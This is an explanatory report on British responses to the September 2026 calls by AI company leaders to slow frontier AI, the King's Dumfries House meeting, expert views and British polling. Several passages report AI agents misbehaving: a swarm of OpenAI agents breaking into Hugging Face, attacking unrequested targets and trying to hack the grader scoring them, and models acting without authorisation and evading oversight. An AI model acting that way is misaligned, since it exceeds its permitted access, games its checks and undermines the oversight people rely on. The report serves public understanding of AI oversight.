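# British reaction to the September 2026 calls to slow AI, and the King's meeting with AI leaders

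## The September 2026 slowdown calls and the British institutions involved

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow the rate at which it makes AI models more capable. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, and Elon Musk agreed the same day. In this report, "the slowdown calls" means these statements and those other AI company leaders made that month. The calls concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

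Britain's response came partly from its government and partly, more unusually, from its monarch. On 17 September King Charles III gathered AI leaders, officials and others at Dumfries House in Ayrshire, Scotland (the Dumfries House meeting). On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten non-binding principles on AI that grew out of the meeting (the Dumfries House Principles). The press was already reporting the King's plans on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay came out, so the meeting was not a reply to the essay.

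### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The argument had started inside Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported. He used "superintelligence" to mean systems, expected soon, that could hack anything and transform any field overnight. He added that some people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. This is a claim about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic harm to humanity's future.

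The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. People had resigned from both companies over safety before, but this time a senior colleague who was staying agreed. He was Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the research into making AI systems do what their makers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. On 11 September Joe Benton, who used to work on an Anthropic safety team, published a similar warning, and Amodei published his essay a day later. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to Coxon.

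### What Amodei asked for, and why

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." One reason, Amodei wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become good enough to help build their successors, a process usually called recursive self-improvement. Amodei also feared that, left unchecked, this process would outrun people's ability to understand and control what they had built. The extreme outcome is loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

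The other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

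OpenAI described the July episode more narrowly. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" by looking for secret information it could use to cheat. Some researchers also objected to the word "rogue" for software that was pursuing a goal people had set. Neither point much weakens Amodei's case, since an agent that breaks into a stranger's computers to pass a test is dangerous whatever one calls its motive. The incident is evidence of how badly such agents can behave, but the forecast of six to twelve months is shakier because it depends on a guess about how quickly they will become more capable.

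Amodei thinks slowing AI could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, by giving researchers an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. People had proposed a pause as early as 2023, but he thought it made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, much as experiments on bacteria would reveal little about human psychology. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those failures directly.

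Amodei said that companies and governments did not have to take the plan's three steps strictly in order, and that some would be much harder than others.

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give a team of outsiders ongoing access like that of an employee, with desks, badges and company laptops. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank.
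- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree common safety standards and limits on "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the United States, competitors who make such agreements may break antitrust law, so this step needs government help, possibly in the form of waivers.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all.

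According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, seemed to him the most feasible. A deal to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves, which he compared to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent.

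Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators immediately and on its own, as a public, voluntary commitment that no law requires and no regulator enforces. Amodei also called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, which would take a binding rule with a legal duty, a body that checks compliance and a penalty for breach. On X the same day, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, went further and asked for a national law that would make testing of frontier models compulsory and let the government block unsafe ones.

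The essay was much vaguer about the slowdown itself. Amodei said that "pacing" did not mean halting model training or technical progress, only that companies should take adequate time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He did not specify how much time was adequate. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, had already defined the term more precisely as influencing when developers, in one country or worldwide, build AIs that exceed a stated level of capability, which requires a policy to set both a capability level and a date.

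Anyone in Britain who endorsed or rejected a slowdown in September was responding to a proposal that did not say how much to slow down. Amodei gave a figure only in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined principles for legislation. It also described an experiment in which Anthropic, for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, would not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost lost for words at this. Häggström had earlier compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought that slowing to 85 was a fairer comparison. Amodei had called the waiting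 period a "first small step", so pacing might come to mean more than this.

### The replies from other AI leaders

Altman wrote on X, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman also told employees the company was considering slowing its development of AI tools. Altman differed somewhat from Amodei on the role of law. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting.

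Musk replied, "Dario is right". He had warned about AI for years. He also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, which, as Berkowitz noted, is a major customer for his data centres.

The most relevant reply for Britain came from Demis Hassabis, the founder of London-based Google DeepMind. He wrote in a post that the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported on 13 September. In July he had called for a US-based global standards organisation for AI, so the common standards in Amodei's plan were close to something he already wanted.

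Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against slowing development at a San Francisco conference on 15 September. "Run as fast as you can," he said, according to a Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case for concentrating economic and technological power in Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market listings, and sceptics had long suspected that talk of danger served to make the companies' products look powerful. Coxon, who had just quit his job at one of the two companies, insisted that his warning was no "marketing stunt".

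Amodei had promised to let evaluators in, and Altman said his company was willing to do the same. No leader committed their company to a date, a capability level or a rate of progress.

### The British institutions

The King is head of state but has no power over policy. Ministers govern, and by convention the monarch stays out of party politics and takes no side on contested questions. He does have convening power, the ability to bring people together through his standing or prestige. A royal official told Politico that at Dumfries House the King would "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate" and would not offer his own views. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* retold Politico's story on 8 September.

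The distinction is less clear in practice. After the meeting, the Associated Press reported that the King had urged AI leaders to keep the technology under control and beneficial for people and the planet, in a story ABC News carried as *The king and AI* (2026). That is a view, although almost nobody opposes it. He had made a similar appeal in a 2023 speech, calling for people to work together against AI's "significant risks", and in November 2025 he handed Huang a copy of the speech, according to the BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers*.

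This longer interest is also relevant to why he called the meeting. Nobody had announced it by 8 September, when Politico reported the plans from two anonymous sources. But the sources already had the venue right, and one of them named Huang, who did attend. Six days later, CP24 ran a Reuters story headlined *King Charles to host AI leaders after dire warnings from researchers* (2026), which gives the order of events correctly but could mislead readers about the cause. The slowdown calls cannot explain why the guests were invited, though they may well have changed what the guests talked about.

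Dumfries House is the headquarters of the King's Foundation, a charity that Charles founded in 1990. He is its Royal Founding President (D'Cruz, 2026, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*). The foundation provided the venue for the discussion, which a different charity ran.

That charity, the Ditchley Foundation, is independent of the Crown. For decades it has held off-the-record talks on international questions, mostly between British and American participants, on the theory that people speak more frankly without an audience. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), it organised the September meeting and then ran the further confidential discussions from which the principles evolved. Because the discussions were confidential, outsiders cannot see who argued for what.

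The government of Prime Minister Andy Burnham, which decides policy, favoured international agreement to keep AI under human control. Kanishka Narayan became Britain's first cabinet-level AI minister in July 2026. The Next Web thought the official channels were working badly that September. Trade disagreements had suspended a technology deal between Britain and the United States. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's plan for exploiting AI, had just resigned as chair of ARIA, a state agency that funds research, after taking a job at Anthropic. Narayan had to explain how the government had cleared the move.

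The UK AI Security Institute is the government body that tests frontier AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Britain therefore had official testers well before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. His proposal goes beyond testing, as it would put outsiders inside a company to watch how it trains its models.

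### Chronology, 8 September to 4 December 2026

- **8 September:** Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.
- **8 September:** The press reports that the King will host AI leaders at Dumfries House.
- **11 September:** Benton explains why he left Anthropic's safety team.
- **12 September:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*; Altman and Musk agree with it.
- **13 September:** The press reports Hassabis's qualified support.
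- **14 September:** Reuters reports that the King's guests will discuss whether AI needs shared principles.
- **15 September:** Amodei repeats his call in San Francisco, and Huang argues against slowing down.
- **17 September:** The King hosts the Dumfries House meeting.
- **After 17 September:** The Ditchley Foundation runs further confidential talks on the principles.
- **November:** Amodei publishes the second part of his essay, with the 14-day waiting period.
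- **4 December:** The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles, with a launch at Buckingham Palace.

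## What experts told the British press about how worried to be

The experts British news outlets turned to when covering the September warnings disagreed about how near the danger was and whether people who work for AI companies are good judges of it. Many appeared on their own, in an interview or a signed column. Some spoke a few days before Amodei's essay and others not until October.

### The TechRadar round-up

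TechRadar, a technology site owned by the British publisher Future, asked a group of experts for their views. Benedict Collins compiled the responses in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published on 14 September, two days after Amodei argued that slowing down would give alignment research more time. The experts included John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, and Ryan McCurdy, a vice-president at the software company Liquibase.

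Strand had been inclined to think the slowdown calls were "purely performative", but concluded from the weekend's news that their sincerity hardly mattered. President Trump had told reporters that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, while Beijing had dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Strand argued that a company or country will slow down only if it believes its rivals will too, and that the world's two strongest powers both had enormous incentives to carry on.

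Strand compared the moment to 1950, when the physicist Leó Szilárd publicly described a cobalt bomb, a weapon that might produce enough radioactive fallout to make the Earth uninhabitable. Szilárd wanted to show where the technology could lead, not to encourage anyone to build it. The nuclear powers eventually found the consequences serious enough to start discussing limits, and Strand expects something similar with AI. Strand thinks restrictions adopted by a single company or country will be hard to maintain until China, the United States and the main AI companies negotiate together.

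This argument is mostly about whether a slowdown can work, but bringing up a doomsday weapon also suggests that the problem is serious. The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it first looks, because the superpowers agreed to limit their arsenals only after each had built thousands of warheads, and Amodei thought a dangerous swarm of agents might be six to twelve months away.

### Loss of control as a near danger

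Coxon gave the starkest answer, telling the BBC that at the current rate of progress there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future", as quoted by TechRadar. Hubinger, the colleague who had publicly agreed with him, saw a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to a 9 September BBC report cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

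Geoffrey Hinton, the British-born computer scientist whom journalists often call a godfather of AI, gave a similar figure. He told BBC Newsnight that a 10% risk of human extinction was a not unreasonable estimate, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. The same article reports that recent progress had led Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher about to join the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, to see a meaningful risk. He wrote that AI's abilities were growing so fast that people might very soon lose control of it permanently, with catastrophic results, and that most people could die.

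None of them needs to show that disaster is likely. If the chance of extinction over ten years is 10%, and the danger is the same every year, the chance in any one year is about 1%. No regulator would license a power station with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone in the country, and AI puts the whole world at risk. On this view, the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue at full speed.

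The number is based on two kinds of evidence. The first is the pace of progress, which Hubinger and Christiano both cited. Faster progress leaves people less time to notice and correct a fault. The second is misbehaviour that has already occurred, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. If today's agents sometimes break into systems to pass a test, a much more capable system with the same fault could do far more damage before anyone stopped it.

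A figure like 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement, because there is no record of other civilisations that built advanced AI from which to calculate how many survived. The estimates also agree less closely than they seem to. Hubinger's covers the next ten years, Hinton's has no date attached in The Next Web's account, and Coxon's "strong chance" has no number and assumes that nobody slows down. The estimates aren't independent either, since people in this small field have been discussing one another's estimates for years.

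The lack of evidence behind the 10% figure is a good reason not to treat it as a scientific result, but it doesn't justify calm, because someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand is guessing too. Readers could fairly conclude that several well-informed people thought the risk was far too high to accept, and that nobody could tell them whether it was 2% or 20%.

Less famous people in the industry were worried too. Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, said in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down, and The Next Web reports that roughly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter to the US government in July. It is harder to say what share of the workforce signed, or how many of those who did not sign disagreed.

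### Harms that have already happened

Other experts thought the extinction debate was the wrong place to start. In Hall's article for the American magazine Scientific American, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security specialists argued that the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

There are good reasons for this. After a real break-in, investigators can find out which systems the agents entered, how they got in and who should have noticed, then write a rule that would have stopped it. Nobody can do the same with a 10% chance of extinction. Better oversight is also worth having whichever side is right about the long run, because a company that cannot keep its agents out of other people's computers this year is unlikely to control much more capable ones later. Cyberattacks, fraud and lost jobs also hurt particular people,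 who can say what happened to them and ask for a remedy.

The weakness of this argument is that it judges future damage by past damage. The July incident caused minimal economic harm, and by that measure it would rank below an ordinary outbreak of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). But Amodei and Hubinger were worried about what the same behaviour would do in a more capable system. Ordinary computer security also assumes that defenders will still be around to fix the flaw after a breach. That has been true of nearly every attack so far, but it would not be true of the one Coxon had in mind.

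The two camps often interpret the same incident differently. Security specialists see the July break-in at Hugging Face as a containment failure that better practice could have prevented, while Hubinger sees it as an early example of a problem that nobody yet knows how to fix. Both can be right about the break-in, but they disagree about whether the fixes that work on today's agents will keep working as the agents improve, and there is no way to tell from this incident.

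### Exaggeration and self-interest

Philip Ball, a British science writer, rejected the warnings outright. His article *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), published in the weekly The New World on 14 September, argued that people who work in AI are not gurus, that most of their predictions have been wrong, and that a job in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which he wrote for Prospect magazine, described the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed on everyone else.

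Ball's argument is strongest on incentives. As sceptics had already noted, talk of danger can make a company's products seem more powerful. People who have spent their careers among colleagues with the same fears may also stop noticing how many assumptions those fears rest on. The British press does not treat oil executives as the main authorities on climate change, and Ball's objection to treating AI executives as the main authorities on AI follows the same logic.

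But an interest in a claim does not make the claim false, and opponents of a slowdown had interests too. Jensen Huang, who opposed one, sells the chips that companies would buy fewer of if they slowed down. Ball's argument is strongest against the chief executives and weakest against the people who left. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic, but admitting that the company had no plan yet was poor publicity for it.

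The point about bad predictions is also weaker than it sounds. A poor forecasting record is a reason to take a wider range of outcomes seriously, including the frightening ones. Some of the best-known predictions also can't be judged yet. In 2025 Amodei said AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, a period that runs until 2030.

Brent Mittelstadt, who works on data ethics, and Sandra Wachter, who works on regulation, are professors at the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Expert Comment*, published by their university on 20 October, they argued that the public, which helps to pay for AI, should not settle for promises of growth when the companies building it say it could threaten humanity's existence (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026). Their argument applies whether or not the warnings are accurate, because the public gets a bad deal if the companies are exposing it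 to a terrible risk in return for growth that may not arrive, and also if they are frightening people for their own ends.

### Why a round-up is not a survey

Counting the experts quoted on each side in these pieces would not have shown how common each view was among researchers. An editor picks the people in a round-up, usually from those who answer the phone quickly and have something definite to say. Researchers who are unsure, or who think the question is badly put, tend not to appear. A survey, by contrast, puts the same question to a sample of a defined group, such as everyone who published at the main AI conferences in a given year, and reports how many people declined to answer.

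TechRadar's two experts came from a security firm and a database software company. Both know a good deal about computer systems, but neither builds frontier AI. Strand discussed rivalry between states, and McCurdy started from the extra time a slowdown might give AI companies. Neither said how worried the public should be. But the site titled its page "Why experts question the validity of an AI slowdown", and someone who read no further could have taken that as the view of experts in general.

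In any case, round-ups quote too few experts to show what AI researchers as a whole think. If an editor picked five AI researchers at random and all five gave the same answer to a question, the share of all AI researchers who would give that answer could still be as low as about 48%, by the usual 95% standard. With two researchers, it could be as low as 16%. Real round-ups are even less reliable, because nobody picks the names at random.

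It is also unclear who counts as an expert on human extinction. Hinton knows neural networks, Strand knows how intruders get into company systems, and Ball has written about science for decades, but nobody has experience forecasting an event that has never happened. A round-up can still introduce readers to arguments they hadn't heard. Strand's point about rivals is useful however many experts agree with it.

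### What the British public thought

Pollsters do use a common question and a sample chosen to resemble the population, so they can measure how worried the British were, though not how worried they should have been. Ipsos (2026) published the poll closest in time to the slowdown calls, releasing early results from its Global Trends survey on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay. It found that 62% of British adults agreed with the statement "I fear that technological progress is destroying our lives", seven points more than in 2025 and the highest since Ipsos first asked in 1997. Agreement was the same across age groups and only slightly lower among people with higher incomes or more education.

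People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, and this one is dramatic, so 62% may overstate how many Britons think technology is destroying their lives. That tendency does not explain the rise, because Ipsos used the same statement each time. Ipsos also found that 35% thought AI was having a positive impact on the world, while 49% disagreed. The changes Ipsos reports imply an almost even split a year earlier, at about 42% to 41%. Only two countries in the study were less positive. Ipsos collected these answers before Amodei published his essay, so the essay cannot have caused the unease about AI that they show.

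On 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked Britons whether AI "ending all human life is a realistic or unrealistic prospect". A respondent who says "realistic" may mean anything from a remote possibility to a likely event. Hubinger's 10% surely counts as realistic, but 1% might too.

A fortnight later, YouGov asked in *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) about trust in AI companies "to be able to control their models" and to prevent their use in hacking confidential data. The question combines two different worries, since a company might keep perfect control of a model and still sell it to a criminal, or screen its customers carefully and lose control of the model. YouGov summarised the mood after the September warnings in the headline *Britons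 are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

The best source on what people were worried about is a study that the polling company Opinium carried out for King's College London between 16 and 22 April 2026. It found more negative than positive feeling about AI, though many people had not made up their minds, and parents were much more likely to be worried than excited. Much of the worry was about work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten were worried about the economic effects and six in ten expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Half expected something worse than a normal recession, and one in five expected civil unrest. Nearly six in ten agreed with Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs.

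Fear that AI could cause human extinction had been growing for some years, from a low base. In 2023 YouGov asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* reports that 17% named AI, up from 7% in February 2022, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. The share who expected an extinction event in their own lifetime had hardly changed from around one in ten.

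The polls also show little sign that talk of the apocalypse, which Ball called a distraction, has distracted the public on a large scale. If it had, worries about jobs and privacy would probably have faded as the warnings got louder. In October 2026, after a month of extinction headlines, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* still found concern concentrated on privacy and trust. The talk may have distracted ministers or journalists, whom these polls do not measure.

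The warnings also did little for the companies' reputations, if that was their purpose. Three in five Britons did not like the big AI companies, according to Hale's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (2 October 2026). YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that in 2023 only 17% of Conservative voters and 13% of Labour voters were confident that British governments could handle AI. The public nevertheless worried about AI and wanted it controlled, according to a December 2025 survey of 2,911 UK adults described in Diffusion.Au's *UK Compass*. Half of Britons were using AI every week at the time.

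## The King's meeting at Dumfries House

On Thursday 17 September 2026 the King welcomed about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers to Dumfries House, an eighteenth-century country house in East Ayrshire. He opened the meeting with a speech about the promise and danger of AI, and the guests then talked in private. None of the executives publicly committed to any changes as a result.

### Why the King called the meeting

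The King had been meeting the industry's leaders for about a year. The Next Web reports that Huang and Altman were among the guests at his Windsor Castle banquet during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. That November he presented awards to Huang and other AI figures. On his own state visit to Washington in April 2026, he met Huang again, along with executives from Apple, Amazon and Google.

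The official purpose of the Dumfries House meeting was to find uses of AI that "benefit society, strengthen local communities, and improve lives", according to O'Sullivan's (2026) report for the Scottish technology site FutureScot, *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence*. The guests were to consider whether they could establish shared principles to guide how people apply AI in future, so that it would serve human dignity and the flourishing of people and the planet, as well as efficiency.

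This was a different question from the one Amodei had raised five days earlier. Principles for applying AI are mostly about what people do with a finished system, such as whether a hospital may let it decide who gets treatment. Amodei was asking how quickly companies should build the next system, and people who agreed on how to use AI could still disagree about that pace. The organisers probably chose their question before the slowdown calls began, since they were already planning the meeting. The King widened the question slightly in his speech by asking the guests to consider the "fundamental principles" that should guide the development of AI.

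### Who was there

Nobody published a guest list beforehand, and press reports name only a few of the attendees. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News gives the fullest account of the day. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) adds some of what the executives said.

| Guest | Position | Evidence of attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia | Spoke after the King; press photograph |
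| Demis Hassabis | Chair of Google DeepMind | Press photograph with the King and Huang |
| Sarah Friar | Chief financial officer of OpenAI | Named by ABC News and Stan |
| Kanishka Narayan | Britain's AI minister | Named by ABC News and O'Sullivan |
| An adviser to the Pope, probably Paolo Benanti | Adviser to the Vatican on AI | O'Sullivan reports the adviser's presence; The Next Web had named Benanti as an invited guest |
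| At least one representative of Anthropic | Not named | Reported by O'Sullivan and Stan |

The Anthropic entry is the least certain. The Associated Press said only that Buckingham Palace expected a representative of the company. O'Sullivan and Stan both reported that Anthropic was represented, so someone very probably attended, but neither named the person.

Amodei almost certainly did not attend. He was the most talked-about person in the industry that week, and a reporter who knew he was there would have mentioned it, but the Associated Press story discusses his essay and does not say he attended. Altman was probably absent too, since the press named Friar, his finance chief, as OpenAI's representative. Musk does not appear in these accounts either. The three men whose statements on 12 September had started the public argument about slowing down seem to have missed the meeting, while Huang,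 their best-known opponent, attended and gave a speech. Of the executives named as attending, only Hassabis, who had called the direction of Amodei's plan correct, was known to have personally supported a slowdown.

The companies named in the reports are Nvidia, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three are American, and Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, Alphabet. The reports mention no Chinese company, although Amodei's plan would eventually need China's agreement. Only five or six of the about 30 people in the room were identified, so Chinese guests or critics of the industry may also have attended.

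The meeting with the King took place on 17 September only, which is the date of the press photographs, the palace's statement and the published speech. Some reports describe a two-day meeting that began on 16 September, but the accounts by the Associated Press, O'Sullivan and Stan mention no session that day. A longer programme would not have been unusual for Ditchley, whose 2025 conference on AI and national security ran from 27 February to 1 March, and guests who had flown from California may well have arrived on the evening of the 16th.

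### What was public and what was private

The King spoke first, then Huang. Photographers were there for the arrivals. That afternoon, The News International's *Palace releases King Charles message as monarch warns AI leaders* (2026) reported that the palace had released a group photograph with a message from the King. The palace also published the full text of his speech.

The King's remarks are public, but what the guests said during the Ditchley Foundation's discussion is not. The Next Web had warned in its preview on 8 September that the public record might show only that the event had happened.

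Ditchley normally lets participants in such discussions use the substance of what they heard, but they may never tell an outsider who said it. The Ditchley Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and national security in 2025* (2025), the programme of the 2025 conference, sets out this rule, which covers conversations over dinner as well as the formal sessions. Participants also attend in a personal capacity and do not speak for any country or institution.

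Ditchley probably applied the same rule at Dumfries House. If so, the meeting could not have produced a commitment from any company. Friar could say what she thought OpenAI should do, but she could not promise that OpenAI would do it. The rule suits people drafting principles, because they can include a good idea without anyone having to take responsibility for it, but it is poorly suited to a public that wants promises.

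There is a reasonable case for this kind of secrecy. An executive whose company is preparing to sell shares has to be careful about saying in public that its product might be dangerous, and newspapers may report what a minister says while thinking aloud. But secrecy also means outsiders have to trust that anyone spoke frankly.

### What the King said

The King began by suggesting that everyone present might agree that AI's "substance and its pace" were intriguing "and deeply concerning in equal measure". He gave medicine and the life sciences as examples of AI's capacity to save life, then said that its creators were increasingly warning that it could develop "darker capacities", perhaps including the capacity to take life.

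British monarchs rarely tell guests that their products might kill people, but the King took care to present this as the guests' own warning. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all said something similar in the previous ten days, and he repeated it to an audience that included their colleagues and competitors.

He also wanted people to think urgently about the "existential dangers" that would follow if AI fell "into the wrong hands" and somebody used it to cause a catastrophe. This point was narrower than the headlines suggested. It concerned misuse, in which a terrorist or a hostile state uses a system that works as intended, whereas Coxon and Hubinger mainly feared loss of control. The two dangers call for different responses, because keeping a powerful model away from criminals does not help if the model is dangerous in the hands of its own developers.

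The King came closer to expressing their fear in the passage that most reports quoted. He said that people who value humanity and its "vital moral component" were looking anxiously to the guests for reassurance that "we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls". The mention of "destiny" fits the fear of losing control. "Souls", a religious word natural for a king who is also Supreme Governor of the Church of England, suggests that he was also worried about what AI might do to people's character, even if it never harmed anyone physically.

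But a company can reassure the public by saying soothing things, which is much easier than making its systems safer. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators partly for this reason. The King's speech, as the press reported it, proposed no way to check what the companies said.

He also asked how the guests could secure the benefits of AI "with safety at its heart" and build international cooperation and consensus. He told them their task was to keep the technology "firmly in the service of humanity, community and the natural world".

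The mention of the natural world reflects an idea Charles has promoted for most of his adult life, that people should work in harmony with nature. In *The State of the Global Environment*, an address he gave at Lincoln University in New Zealand as Prince of Wales, he criticised vast single-crop plantations and farmers' reliance on artificial fertiliser. He argued that the fertiliser had let farmers ignore the health of the soil, and that they now faced declining yields from degraded land.

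He did not explain what this had to do with AI until December, when he said Harmony was a reminder to consider innovation "within the wider systems upon which we all depend", according to The New Indian Express' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). As in farming, a technique can raise output for years while damaging something that nobody is measuring, and the damage may be expensive to repair by the time it shows. This is a good reason to look for the side effects of AI early, though it does not settle how fast anyone should build it.

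### Whether he took a side on pace

The King said that the pace of AI was concerning but also called it intriguing, and he did not ask anyone to slow down. He named no company or country and did not endorse Amodei's plan.

The King came nearest to endorsing a slowdown when he asked whether the world needed "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". This implies a deadline after which controls will no longer help. Companies could meet it by delaying the dangerous systems, as Amodei wanted, or researchers could meet it by developing the controls faster. Amodei's case for a slowdown also depends on the claim that safety research cannot catch up by speeding up alone, which the King did not address.

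Huang spoke next and easily reconciled the King's concern with his own view. He said it was up to each company to test its products and to "hold it back and keep engineering" if one was not safe enough. Both Amodei and Huang could accept the King's speech, so the King had not taken either side.

The press described the King's request less carefully. The National, a newspaper based in Abu Dhabi, ran Blackhurst's (2026) story under the headline *King Charles urges action on AI curbs before it's 'too late'* and added below it that the monarch had stepped into the dispute over the technology. "Curbs" suggests restrictions on the companies, but the King had asked for means of control, which might equally be better engineering.

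### Whether he only listened

On 8 September, a royal official said that the King would not offer his own views, The Next Web reported. But the King then gave a speech in which he described AI's development as deeply concerning and its misuse as an urgent danger. He also argued, in a rhetorical question beginning with "surely", that the world needed controls before it was too late.

The palace seems to have dropped the earlier line before the meeting started. On the morning of the 17th, Stanciuc (2026), in *King Charles to tell AI leaders*, reported that the King would urge the executives to keep AI in the service of humanity. Nine days earlier, the same site had reported that he did not intend to tell them what he thought.

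The official's statement is easier to defend if "views" meant opinions on contested policy. The King did not say whether Britain should pass an AI law, whether governments should be able to block a model's release, or whether companies should slow down. Few people in any party would object to keeping AI under human control. International cooperation was a slightly bolder subject, because the United States had been asking the G20, the group of large economies, not to create mechanisms for governing AI. But the British government favoured international agreement, so the King was not contradicting his own ministers. The palace would have been more accurate to say that he would express concern without recommending a policy.

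### The message to Bletchley Park in 2023

The King had addressed an AI summit once before. In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the country house where codebreakers worked during the Second World War. He did not attend, but he recorded a video message at Buckingham Palace before leaving on a state visit to Kenya, and the organisers played it at the opening session.

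That message was more enthusiastic than the Dumfries House speech. He called AI "one of the greatest technological leaps in the history of human endeavour" (Elston, 2023, *King warns of urgent need to 'combat significant risks of powerful AI'*, Independent). According to the Gibraltar Chronicle, he compared its rise with the discovery of electricity, the splitting of the atom and the harnessing of fire, and said it might help to cure cancer and produce green energy. He also said AI had to remain "safe and secure" and that people urgently needed to work together against its risks.

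The King had already warned in 2023 that AI could advance faster than people could understand it, though he did not ask for a slower pace then either. He was more specific about the danger in 2026. His earlier message referred broadly to "significant risks", whereas at Dumfries House he spoke of AI taking life and of controls arriving too late. The experts had also become more specific. The July break-in at Hugging Face had given them a real case to discuss, and on 16 September, the day before the meeting, OpenAI reported six incidents of worrying behaviour by its models, such as acting without authorisation and evading oversight.

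In 2023 the King had been interested in AI's economic effects as well as its safety. Two weeks before the Bletchley message, in *The King's speech at Mansion House (2023)*, he asked an audience in the City of London whether AI would bring plenty or consume jobs. The 2026 polls suggest that this question was closer than safety to what most Britons worried about.

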